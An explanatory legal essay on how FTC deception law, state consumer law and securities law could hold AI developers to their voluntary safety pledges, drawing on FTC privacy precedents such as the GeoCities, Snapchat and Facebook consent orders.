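# Consumer protection and securities law as enforcers of AI companies' public promises

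## What have AI developers promised the public, and which laws could hold them to it?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have told the public how they will test those systems, secure them and limit their use. A *safety pledge* is a public statement, not required by law, about how an AI developer will manage the risks of its systems. The United States has no federal statute written to enforce such pledges, but its older, general laws against misleading consumers and investors can apply to what AI companies say about safety.

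In July 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to publish a report with every significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had carried out. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) limits this commitment to models more powerful than any then on the market. It calls the commitments voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that releases such a model without a report or publishes a report describing tests nobody ran. Anyone who wants a court to act would have to rely on other law.

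### Why contract law rarely helps

Most safety pledges by AI developers are not contracts with the public. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract when two parties have agreed and each gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A garage's promise to fix a car for $300 meets that test. But if a man tells his whole street that he will paint his fence by spring, his neighbours cannot sue him for failing to do it. The public is usually in the neighbours' position, because it has made no agreement with the developer and gives nothing for the pledge.

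Contract law enforces public promises only in narrow cases. A promise to the whole world can be binding if it is offered in return for a particular act. In the 1890s an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza after using its product as its advertisement directed. A bug bounty works the same way because it offers money to outsiders who report flaws, but a promise to test models carefully isn't offered in return for anything. Courts will also sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return, if a particular person foreseeably acted on that particular promise and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A large customer can also write a developer's safety policy into its own purchase contract and sue for breach, though only on its own behalf.

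### Who else can sue

Consumer protection law and securities law need no bargain, because they turn on whether a statement misled people. They open three routes.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues in its own name on behalf of consumers across the country. It relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It mainly seeks orders that stop the conduct and put duties on the company, and in some cases it also seeks money.

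State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, sue on behalf of their residents under state consumer laws. They typically ask for court orders, civil penalties and refunds. Many of these laws also let private parties sue.

Securities law protects investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can sue on behalf of the investing public, and shareholders can sue, usually as a group, to recover what they lost when the share price fell after the truth came out. The main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers statements connected with buying or selling securities. A company that sells shares to the public for the first time is also legally responsible for its registration statement, the disclosure document it files beforehand.

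Most of these cases depend on five legal concepts, illustrated here with a used-car dealer. A statement is *material* if it would matter to a reasonable consumer's or investor's decision, as "the brakes are new" would to a car buyer. *Reliance* means that the claimant acted because of the statement, so a buyer who never saw the dealer's advertisement did not rely on it. *Standing* is the right of a particular person or body to bring a claim to court, which a buyer whose brakes fail has but a passer-by who dislikes dishonest dealers does not. *Scienter* is the intent or recklessness that a claimant must prove in most securities fraud claims. A dealer who wound back the odometer had it, unlike one who copied a wrong figure from honest-looking papers. *Puffery* is a statement so vague or promotional that the law assumes no reasonable person would rely on it, such as "the best cars in town".

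Puffery is a defence on every route, though the routes differ in how many of the other hurdles they contain. The FTC must show materiality, but it need not prove that any one consumer relied on the statement or that the company meant to deceive. A shareholder who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove materiality, scienter and reliance. A citizen who worries about AI and has bought neither the product nor the shares will usually lack standing.

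### The pledges made to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Some of the commitments are much more specific than others. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming (testing in which people attack a model to make it misbehave) for all major releases within scope, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. They also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to do this. The July 2023 text covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a claimant would first have to show that the model in question qualified.

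The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the FTC could enforce these voluntary commitments. It pointed out that senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed them and that several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes, such as the former US–EU arrangement for transferring personal data. Kelley Drye admitted that much of the wording is loose, but thought the pledges to test models and report their limitations were firm enough to act on immediately.

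The next set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common text. The policy archive AGORA, which holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists American signatories alongside Mistral AI of France, Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

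No other joint pledge goes as far in its wording. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. Each company's actual commitments therefore depend on the framework it later wrote.

### The pledges companies write themselves

Frontier safety policies set out how a company will evaluate its AI models for severe risks and which security measures and safeguards it will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. The policies are meant for anyone who reads them, including customers, regulators, investors and the company's own staff.

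Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place when its models reach certain levels of capability, such as in helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Since December 2025 Anthropic has also had a Frontier Compliance Framework, its compliance document for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. Only the scaling policy, which the company calls voluntary, is a safety pledge in the sense used above.

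Developers publish system cards alongside their models to describe capabilities, known limitations and the results of safety tests. Anthropic issues one with each new model family and adds risk reports every three to six months. Customers and researchers read these documents closely. They consist mostly of statements of fact, as do the routine security descriptions on Anthropic's website, which describe its models as "protected by two-party controls", with access checks for each user and multifactor authentication. An investigator can check such statements against the company's records and find them true or false, but there is almost nothing to check in a vow to prioritise research. Specific technical statements may well expose a company to more risk of deception claims than broad promises do.

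Executives also make pledges, often brief ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of new models and for outside evaluators with a permanent place inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that he agreed and committed to such evaluators, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Such remarks reach the public, including future shareholders, and usually leave the details open. Corporate announcements can be more specific, as when OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to safety research in 2023.

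### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

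The accord describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover

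Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited by Nautilus, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls".

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments on security grounds examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The negotiator argues that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. The pact uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards, and the negotiator judges it less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

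That reading would be hard to fault if the accord were a contract, but deception law works differently. Kelley Drye stressed that the FTC looks at the overall message an ordinary consumer takes away. The accord also has a firmer passage near its end, where the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that their companies "are committed to doing this", according to the extracts The Western Journal printed in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg said the aim was to give "the American people and our customers confidence", as The Hitavada quoted him in *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). A company that had said this would struggle to argue later that it never meant customers to believe the pledge. Two of the four layers are also easy to check, because they require a board to designate an independent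 committee and the company to hire an outside auditor. The quality of the auditor's work would be much harder to litigate.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of any of these pledges, and it covers the oldest joint one. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and applies them to all sixteen signatories. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

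OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The paper reports a very low average for this commitment, but gives it as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference matches the effect of Palantir's score alone, which is zero in the introduction and full marks in the detailed score table.

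The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a developer has sensible reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Companies with no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

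A company that has promised to report publicly can break that promise by publishing nothing. Only five of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting their safety evaluations, the promise made in July 2023. A missing point does not necessarily mean a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough to fall within the commitment.

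Showing that a company did something other than what it told the public usually requires its internal records, which the FTC can demand but the researchers could not. The day after the six companies signed the accord, a person with knowledge of the matter described a broad FTC investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others had broken the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency planned to formally demand information and wanted testimony from top executives. The person expected the FTC to look at harm to consumers from rogue AI systems, but it is unclear how much it will examine the companies' safety pledges.

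## How does the Federal Trade Commission turn a broken promise into a violation?

If an AI developer did something other than what it told the public, the FTC must still show that the mismatch amounts to deception, which Section 5 bans but does not define. The agency set out its test in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter it sent to a congressional committee after reviewing past decisions (FTC, 1983). Two commissioners dissented, but courts have since accepted the test. For example, a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992 (Fair, 2019).

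### The three parts of the deception test

The FTC must first find a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. If a claim is express, its words establish its meaning. The claim in *Kraft* was implied. The company advertised that it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk, which was true. But the FTC found that the advertisements also implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, when about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing.

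The agency could find that claim from the advertisements alone. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) reads *Kraft* as limiting this method to implied claims that are reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. For less obvious claims, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as consumer surveys.

A company can also mislead people by leaving out a fact they need, though it doesn't have to disclose everything they might like to know. An objective claim usually implies that the company has grounds for making it. A developer that advertised its chatbot as safe for children with no evidence either way could be liable just for lacking that evidence.

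The second part of the test is how a consumer acting reasonably would interpret the claim. The 1983 letter uses an example from an older case: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but it isn't deceptive to sell American-made pastry under that name. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to meet this part of the test. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it, so it would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. The FTC also considers the whole message, but fine print often fails to correct a misleading headline because many people read only the headline.

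The third part is materiality, which covers how consumers use a product as well as whether they choose it. That matters here because many people use chatbots without buying anything. The FTC presumes that several kinds of claim are material:

- express claims
- implied claims that the company intended to make
- omissions, where the company knew or should have known that an ordinary consumer needed the information
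- claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, effectiveness or cost

A company can rebut the presumption with evidence. For other claims, the FTC may need its own evidence, such as a survey, credible testimony or proof that customers pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

Under the test, a statement only has to be likely to mislead, so the FTC can win without proving reliance or intent. As Fair notes, it doesn't have to prove actual injury either. The 1983 letter treats injury and materiality as the same thing, since a customer who would have chosen differently without the misleading statement has lost something. The FTC has to prove more if it wants refunds for consumers.

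### The unfairness test

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even when a company has promised nothing. The FTC (1980) explained its approach in a letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote the core of it into the statute. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

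Substantial injury usually means lost money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. The letter gives the example of a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that could put them in the hands of small children. A small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm may be enough, but the FTC said it would not act on "trivial or merely speculative harms", and emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count.

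The agency then weighs the injury against the benefits of the practice and the burdens of a remedy, including any loss of incentives to innovate. Finally, it asks whether consumers could have protected themselves. In another example, salesmen left homeowners little real choice by taking apart their furnaces and refusing to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy. The FTC also recognised that hiring experts to test every product before buying, though possible in theory, would often cost too much.

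### A worked example: the untested model

Suppose an AI developer writes on its website, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." A year later, while that sentence is still on the website, the developer hurries to match a competitor and releases a model that nobody has tested.

The representation is express, so the FTC would have little to interpret. The developer might reply that the sentence was true when written. But customers who read it after the release would take it to cover the new model, and for that model it is false. The 1983 letter also lists failure to perform promised services among the practices the agency has found deceptive.

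The developer would have more room to argue about what a reasonable consumer understood. It might say that the new release was only an update to a model it had already tested, or that "test" included the automated checks its engineers run on all software. A narrow definition buried in a long policy document probably wouldn't help if ordinary customers took "every model" literally. A developer that sells mainly to software companies might do better, because the FTC would judge the sentence by what those buyers know, and they may expect lighter testing for minor updates.

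The FTC would start with two presumptions that the claim is material, one because it is express and the other because it concerns safety. The developer could try to rebut them with a survey showing that its customers choose models on price and speed alone. This rebuttal would be stronger if the tests concerned only catastrophic risks to the world, because customers may care less about those than about harm to themselves.

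It would not matter that the manager who approved the release believed the tests had taken place, or that the model turned out to be harmless.

An unfairness case on the same facts would be harder. If the model deleted customers' files or exposed their passwords, the injury would be easy to show. If nothing had gone wrong, the FTC would have to show that releasing the model was likely to cause substantial injury, which is hard to prove about an untested model. The developer would point to the benefits of an earlier release. The FTC's best argument would be that customers could not have avoided the risk, since they couldn't run the tests themselves and the developer had told them the tests were done.

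### How voluntary privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC has used deception law to enforce voluntary promises since the early days of the commercial internet. No general federal law required websites to publish a privacy policy, but many did, and the agency began comparing those policies with what the companies did in practice.

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, a site where more than 1.8 million members kept personal home pages. The membership form asked for optional details such as income, occupation and marital status, and the company wrote beside them, "We will not share this information with anyone without your permission." According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1999), GeoCities disclosed the details to outside companies, which used them to target advertising at members. The FTC brought the case even though GeoCities' basic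 service was free.

The order banned GeoCities from misrepresenting why it collected personal information and required it to post a prominent privacy notice, obtain parents' consent before collecting information from children, and offer existing members the chance to have their information deleted. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (1998) describes how GeoCities could meet the notice requirement, including the wording of a link to appear wherever the site collected personal information. Because it broke its promise, GeoCities became legally bound by detailed rules that the promise had not contained.

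Three later settlements extended the approach to carelessness, security and new uses of data already collected. In 2001 the drug maker Eli Lilly sent an email to subscribers to a Prozac reminder service that showed all 669 of them one another's addresses. Although the disclosure was accidental, the FTC treated the company's privacy assurances as deceptive because Lilly had not taken appropriate steps to honour them. In 2002 the agency charged Microsoft with overstating the security of Passport, its online sign-in service, without pointing to any breach. The settlement required a security programme and regular checks by an outside professional. Google settled in 2011 over Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail customers' information for Buzz without asking them, despite promising to seek consent before using information for a new purpose. Google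 had to set up a comprehensive privacy programme with outside audits for 20 years, and the FTC soon required much the same of Facebook.

The messaging company Snapchat promised users that their photos and videos would "disappear forever" after a time limit chosen by the sender. The FTC alleged that recipients could keep them indefinitely, according to the law firm Hunton (2014). Recipients could open the messages through other companies' apps, the National Law Review explained, and for a time they could find "deleted" messages by connecting their phones to a computer. The FTC's order bans Snapchat from misrepresenting how far it protects users' information. The company also had to set up a privacy programme that an independent professional would monitor for 20 years, the FTC announced.

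The Snapchat case resembles one the FTC might bring over a specific technical claim in a system card, because anyone with the right tools could show that the claim was false. The Eli Lilly case is closer to that of a developer that sincerely intends to follow its safety policy but never sets up the procedures to do so.

### From investigation to order

To begin an investigation, FTC staff may ask informally for information or send a civil investigative demand, a legal order to produce documents, give testimony or answer written questions. *FTC Consumer Protection Investigations and Enforcement*, a practice note for lawyers, describes most such requests as confidential. A company that objects to a demand can ask the Commission itself to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

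The Commission can act once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a far lower standard than proof. It can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. The two sides often negotiate first. In the FTC's *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc.*, for example, staff gave the company a draft of the complaint they planned to present to the commissioners.

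A company that settles can accept a consent order without admitting liability, but it gives up the right to have a court review the order. The Commission normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). The GeoCities complaint and final order are both dated 5 February 1999 because the parties had already agreed on the outcome.

A company that contests a complaint before the agency faces a much longer process. An administrative judge holds a trial and issues an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the full Commission. The commissioners who approved the complaint may also decide the appeal. The company can go to a federal appeals court only after the Commission rules, and the loser there can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Few companies have wanted to spend years on this when they could settle without admitting wrongdoing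 and often without a fine.

The FTC usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive statement, but once a final order is in place, a court can impose a penalty for each violation of it. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the Buzz order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

The result is a large body of privacy law that judges have rarely examined. Each complaint contains allegations that the company never had to answer at trial, and each order binds only the company that accepted it. The FTC can sometimes seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice, but only if it has found that practice unlawful in a litigated case rather than a settlement. Courts have heard some challenges, and a 2015 ruling let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak data security, but that appeal concerned unfairness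 rather than deception. An AI developer that has enough money and strongly objects to outside monitoring might fight in court, where the privacy settlements would show the FTC's past practice but provide little binding precedent.

### Which AI companies the FTC can sue

The FTC Act covers people, partnerships and corporations, apart from a few groups such as banks and common carriers, which other agencies regulate. It defines a corporation as an entity organised to carry on business "for its own profit or that of its members", which excludes genuine charities.

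Section 5 probably covers public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Both sell products and have investors who hope to share in the profits, so a stated duty to humanity would be a weak argument for exempting them. The International Center for Law & Economics reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 comments to the FTC, writing that AI providers do not typically qualify for the nonprofit exemption.

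The FTC would find it harder to act against a nonprofit parent. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the OpenAI company, could argue that its nonprofit status puts its own statements outside the agency's reach. But in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to act against a nonprofit association because it brought substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The FTC might make a similar argument against a foundation that issued promises to help its company sell products, though a foundation that owns a business differs from an association that serves its members. An independent charity that published safety research and sold nothing would be much safer from FTC action.

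The FTC can act against foreign developers whose business causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involves significant conduct there. A French or Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments and sold its models to American customers could therefore face a deception case, though collecting evidence abroad would be harder.

### Can the FTC enforce the White House commitments?

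The privacy cases support the basic idea of Kelley Drye's 2023 argument that the FTC can enforce these voluntary commitments. Breaking a promise can violate Section 5 even if the company was free not to make it. GeoCities made some of its promises in a newsletter, and Kelley Drye lists blog posts and public forums among the places where a promise can count. The firm also cited FTC cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code.

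The argument does not depend on who runs the agency either. Kelley Drye wrote when the FTC's chair was Lina Khan, who had publicly said that the agency could regulate AI. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, opposed comprehensive new AI rules but said the agency should enforce existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not" (DiResta, 2025, *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*).

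But the cases about transatlantic data transfers, one of Kelley Drye's main precedents, are a weaker match than they first appear. Many of the companies in those cases claimed that their certification was current when it had lapsed, and the FTC could check that against an official list. Nobody certifies compliance with the White House commitments, so the agency would have to prove what a company did inside its own laboratories.

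Loose wording, such as "developing" and "prioritizing", is a bigger problem. Kelley Drye addressed it by relying on the statement's overall impression, but an agency that does this is alleging an implied claim. It therefore loses the automatic presumption that express claims are material, and it may need surveys to prove what consumers understood. A safety claim may still be presumed material, but the FTC must first establish what the claim was. ICLE urges particular caution about inferring what consumers expect from AI, because the market is new and changing quickly.

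Many customers have probably never heard of these commitments, which the companies made at the White House. GeoCities, by contrast, put its promise on the form that members filled in, and the promise concerned their own information. A pledge to test a model for its potential to help build weapons mainly protects people other than the customer, so the FTC may struggle to show that it affected anyone's choice of chatbot.

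Companies that repeated the commitments to their own customers are more exposed to enforcement. Kelley Drye noted that OpenAI posted them on its website and that Microsoft published its own commitments, including one to follow a federal framework for managing AI risks. The simplest case would be against a company that told its customers it would publish a safety report with each significant new model and then released one without a report. The promise would be express, and anyone could see that the report was missing.

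## What did the Facebook privacy orders require, and did they work?

The FTC's dispute with Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is probably the fullest test of whether consent orders work. Facebook accepted its first order in 2012. In 2019, after the government accused it of breaking that order, it agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter one. The FTC has been trying to tighten the second order since 2023, and Meta is fighting that in court.

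### The promises and the first order

In November 2011, the FTC announced an eight-count complaint accusing Facebook of telling people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. For example, Facebook had changed its website so that users' friend lists became public without their approval, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Facebook Settles FTC Charges* (2011). It had allegedly shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. It had also told people who deleted their accounts that nobody could see their photos and videos, which stayed accessible. The FTC also disputed Facebook's claims that it followed the US–EU programme for transferring data and had checked the security of certain apps.

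The allegation that later mattered most concerned apps made by outside developers. Users could choose a setting that limited their information to friends, but the FTC alleged that if one of those friends installed a quiz or a game, its developer could collect the user's information too.

Facebook admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, as is usual in a first settlement, but each later violation could cost it $16,000, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011). Three commissioners voted for the final order, J. Thomas Rosch dissented, and one did not take part. Rosch questioned whether the order covered "all representations made in the Facebook environment", as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement* (2012) reported.

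The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) banned Facebook from misrepresenting how far it protected users' information. Facebook had to get users' express consent before sharing information in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. It also had to run a written privacy programme, which meant putting named employees in charge, identifying foreseeable risks, designing controls against them and testing those controls regularly. The order was to last until July 2032, or for 20 years after any later complaint that Facebook had broken it.

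The consent rule had an exception for sharing started by another user who was authorised to access the information, as long as the sharing stayed roughly within the privacy settings. Facebook could argue that a friend who installed an app was such a user, and that the order therefore allowed the practice at the centre of the complaint to continue.

### Why the assessor missed Cambridge Analytica

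The order required Facebook to have an independent assessor check its privacy programme. Facebook chose the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in data protection, and an FTC enforcement official had to approve the choice. The first report covered six months and each later one covered two years. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and activities, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, but it kept the later ones and had to provide them only if the agency asked.

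Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout.

During those same two years, Facebook learned of a serious misuse of its users' data. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, and had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. When it discovered the transfer in 2015, Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but it did not appear to have a process for verifying the deletion, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*. Most of the public heard about the transfer from newspapers in March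 2018. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that Facebook had not violated the order.

PwC could approve Facebook's controls partly because its review was an attestation, a standard accounting procedure. In an attestation, a company's management states in writing what its controls are and that they work, and the accountant then tests that statement. The accountant's report can be accurate even if management left an important control off the list. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, criticized the FTC's orders for this in 2018, arguing that people mistook such assessments for full audits.

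PwC may well have done what the order required. Assessors had to use procedures generally accepted in their profession, and attestation is one of them. The order also did not expressly require Facebook to tell the assessor about known misuse of data. A more sceptical assessor might still have asked how Facebook checked what developers did with the information they collected, especially since apps were central to the original complaint.

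### The 2019 settlement

According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), the FTC opened an investigation in 2018, and the government sued in July 2019. The government alleged that Facebook had kept misleading settings that hid how friends' apps could collect a user's information, which was similar to the allegation from 2011. It also alleged that Facebook had continued to give many developers data about their users' friends after promising to stop, and had treated developers more leniently when they brought in significant revenue. Finally, it alleged that Facebook had asked people for phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used the numbers for advertising.

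The government accused Facebook of breaking the ban on misrepresentation and failing to run a reasonable privacy programme. It did not accuse Facebook of breaking the consent rule, possibly because that rule had an exception for sharing started by friends.

Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The $5 billion penalty was about 30 times the FTC's previous record of $168 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) included a new FTC order, which placed duties on the company and also on its board and named executives.

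Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, who could not be its executives or employees or have any relationship that would interfere with their judgment. Management must brief the committee every quarter on the privacy programme and any serious risks. The committee also meets the assessor every quarter, partly without management present.

The board can appoint or remove a member of the privacy committee only if the nominating committee, a second committee of independent directors, recommends it. Facebook also had to change its corporate charter so that shareholders need two-thirds of the votes to remove a privacy committee member for doing the job in good faith. Zuckerberg held somewhat less than 60% of the votes, so he could not do this alone.

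These protections had gaps. Zuckerberg still had enough votes to decide ordinary board elections. The two-thirds rule did not protect members of the nominating committee, who could also decide which directors counted as independent.

Compliance officers run the privacy programme day to day. The privacy committee approves their appointment, and only a majority of that committee can remove them. They and Zuckerberg must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order in all material respects, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. The FTC (2019) announced that a false certification exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties. But the order allows Zuckerberg to rely on his own knowledge, statements from responsible staff and summaries of certain reports, so he could sign an inaccurate certification in good faith if his staff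 kept bad news from him.

The new order also changed the assessor's job, largely along the lines the critics had suggested.

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of assessor** | Facebook chooses, with FTC approval | Facebook chooses, with approval from the FTC and the privacy committee |
| **Evidence** | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | The assessor's own review, which cannot rely primarily on management's assertions |
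| **Findings** | Certifies that the controls work well enough | Assesses each part of the programme and identifies gaps and weaknesses |
| **Facebook's duty to the assessor** | No express duty to disclose facts | Must disclose all material facts and provide relevant material, unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege |
| **Reports to the FTC** | First report automatically, later ones on request | Every report, normally within ten days of completion |

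Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before releasing it. If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the information of 500 or more users, it must report this to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. Such a rule would have required Facebook to report the Cambridge Analytica misuse after confirming it in 2015.

### Was the settlement tough enough?

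The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The majority's *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2019) argued that Facebook was accepting far more than the FTC could expect to win after years of litigation. No court had imposed anything close to this penalty for a privacy violation, and a judge might have refused to redesign the company's board.

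Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissented. Chopra objected that the order did not change the business model behind the violations, because Facebook would still earn more from advertising by collecting more data. The company could largely decide how much to collect, provided it documented the risks. He also thought the penalty might be smaller than Facebook's gains from its misconduct. Slaughter would have preferred to take both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The penalty was large, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, but the company could pay it without changing how it made money.

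Both dissenters also criticised how broadly the settlement released Facebook from liability. It resolved every claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the first order before 12 June 2019, whether or not the FTC knew of the violation. It also resolved all the consumer protection claims against them that the agency knew about. Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked the court to reject the agreement, mainly because of this clause.

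Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved Facebook's settlement with the government in April 2020. In his opinion, he called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that he might well have chosen different remedies after a trial. But because his role was to review the settlement, not write it, he gave the government considerable deference and concluded that the terms went far enough. He warned that Facebook could expect a harsher penalty if it violated them.

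The majority's argument is hard to test because the FTC never took the case to trial. The FTC probably did obtain more money than a court would have awarded. But the dissenters objected mainly to what Facebook could still do after paying, and the size of the penalty doesn't resolve that objection.

### The fight over a third order

In May 2023 the FTC started a proceeding to change the order. It relied partly on an early assessment under the new terms, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. The assessor had found gaps and weaknesses that the agency alleged together presented substantial risks to the public. The published version of the FTC's 2025 decision redacts the number of gaps and weaknesses. The agency also alleged that some apps could still receive people's information after 90 days without use, although Meta had told users otherwise, and that children using the Messenger Kids app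 had been able to communicate with people their parents had not approved.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to begin the proceeding, questioned whether the alleged violations were closely enough connected to the ban on profiting from minors' data.

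Meta said the allegations were without merit. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*, the company said it would have invested $5 billion in its privacy programme between 2019 and the end of 2023. The filings listed in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) show that Meta obtained several extensions and did not file its full response until April 2024. In the meantime, it started two separate court challenges.

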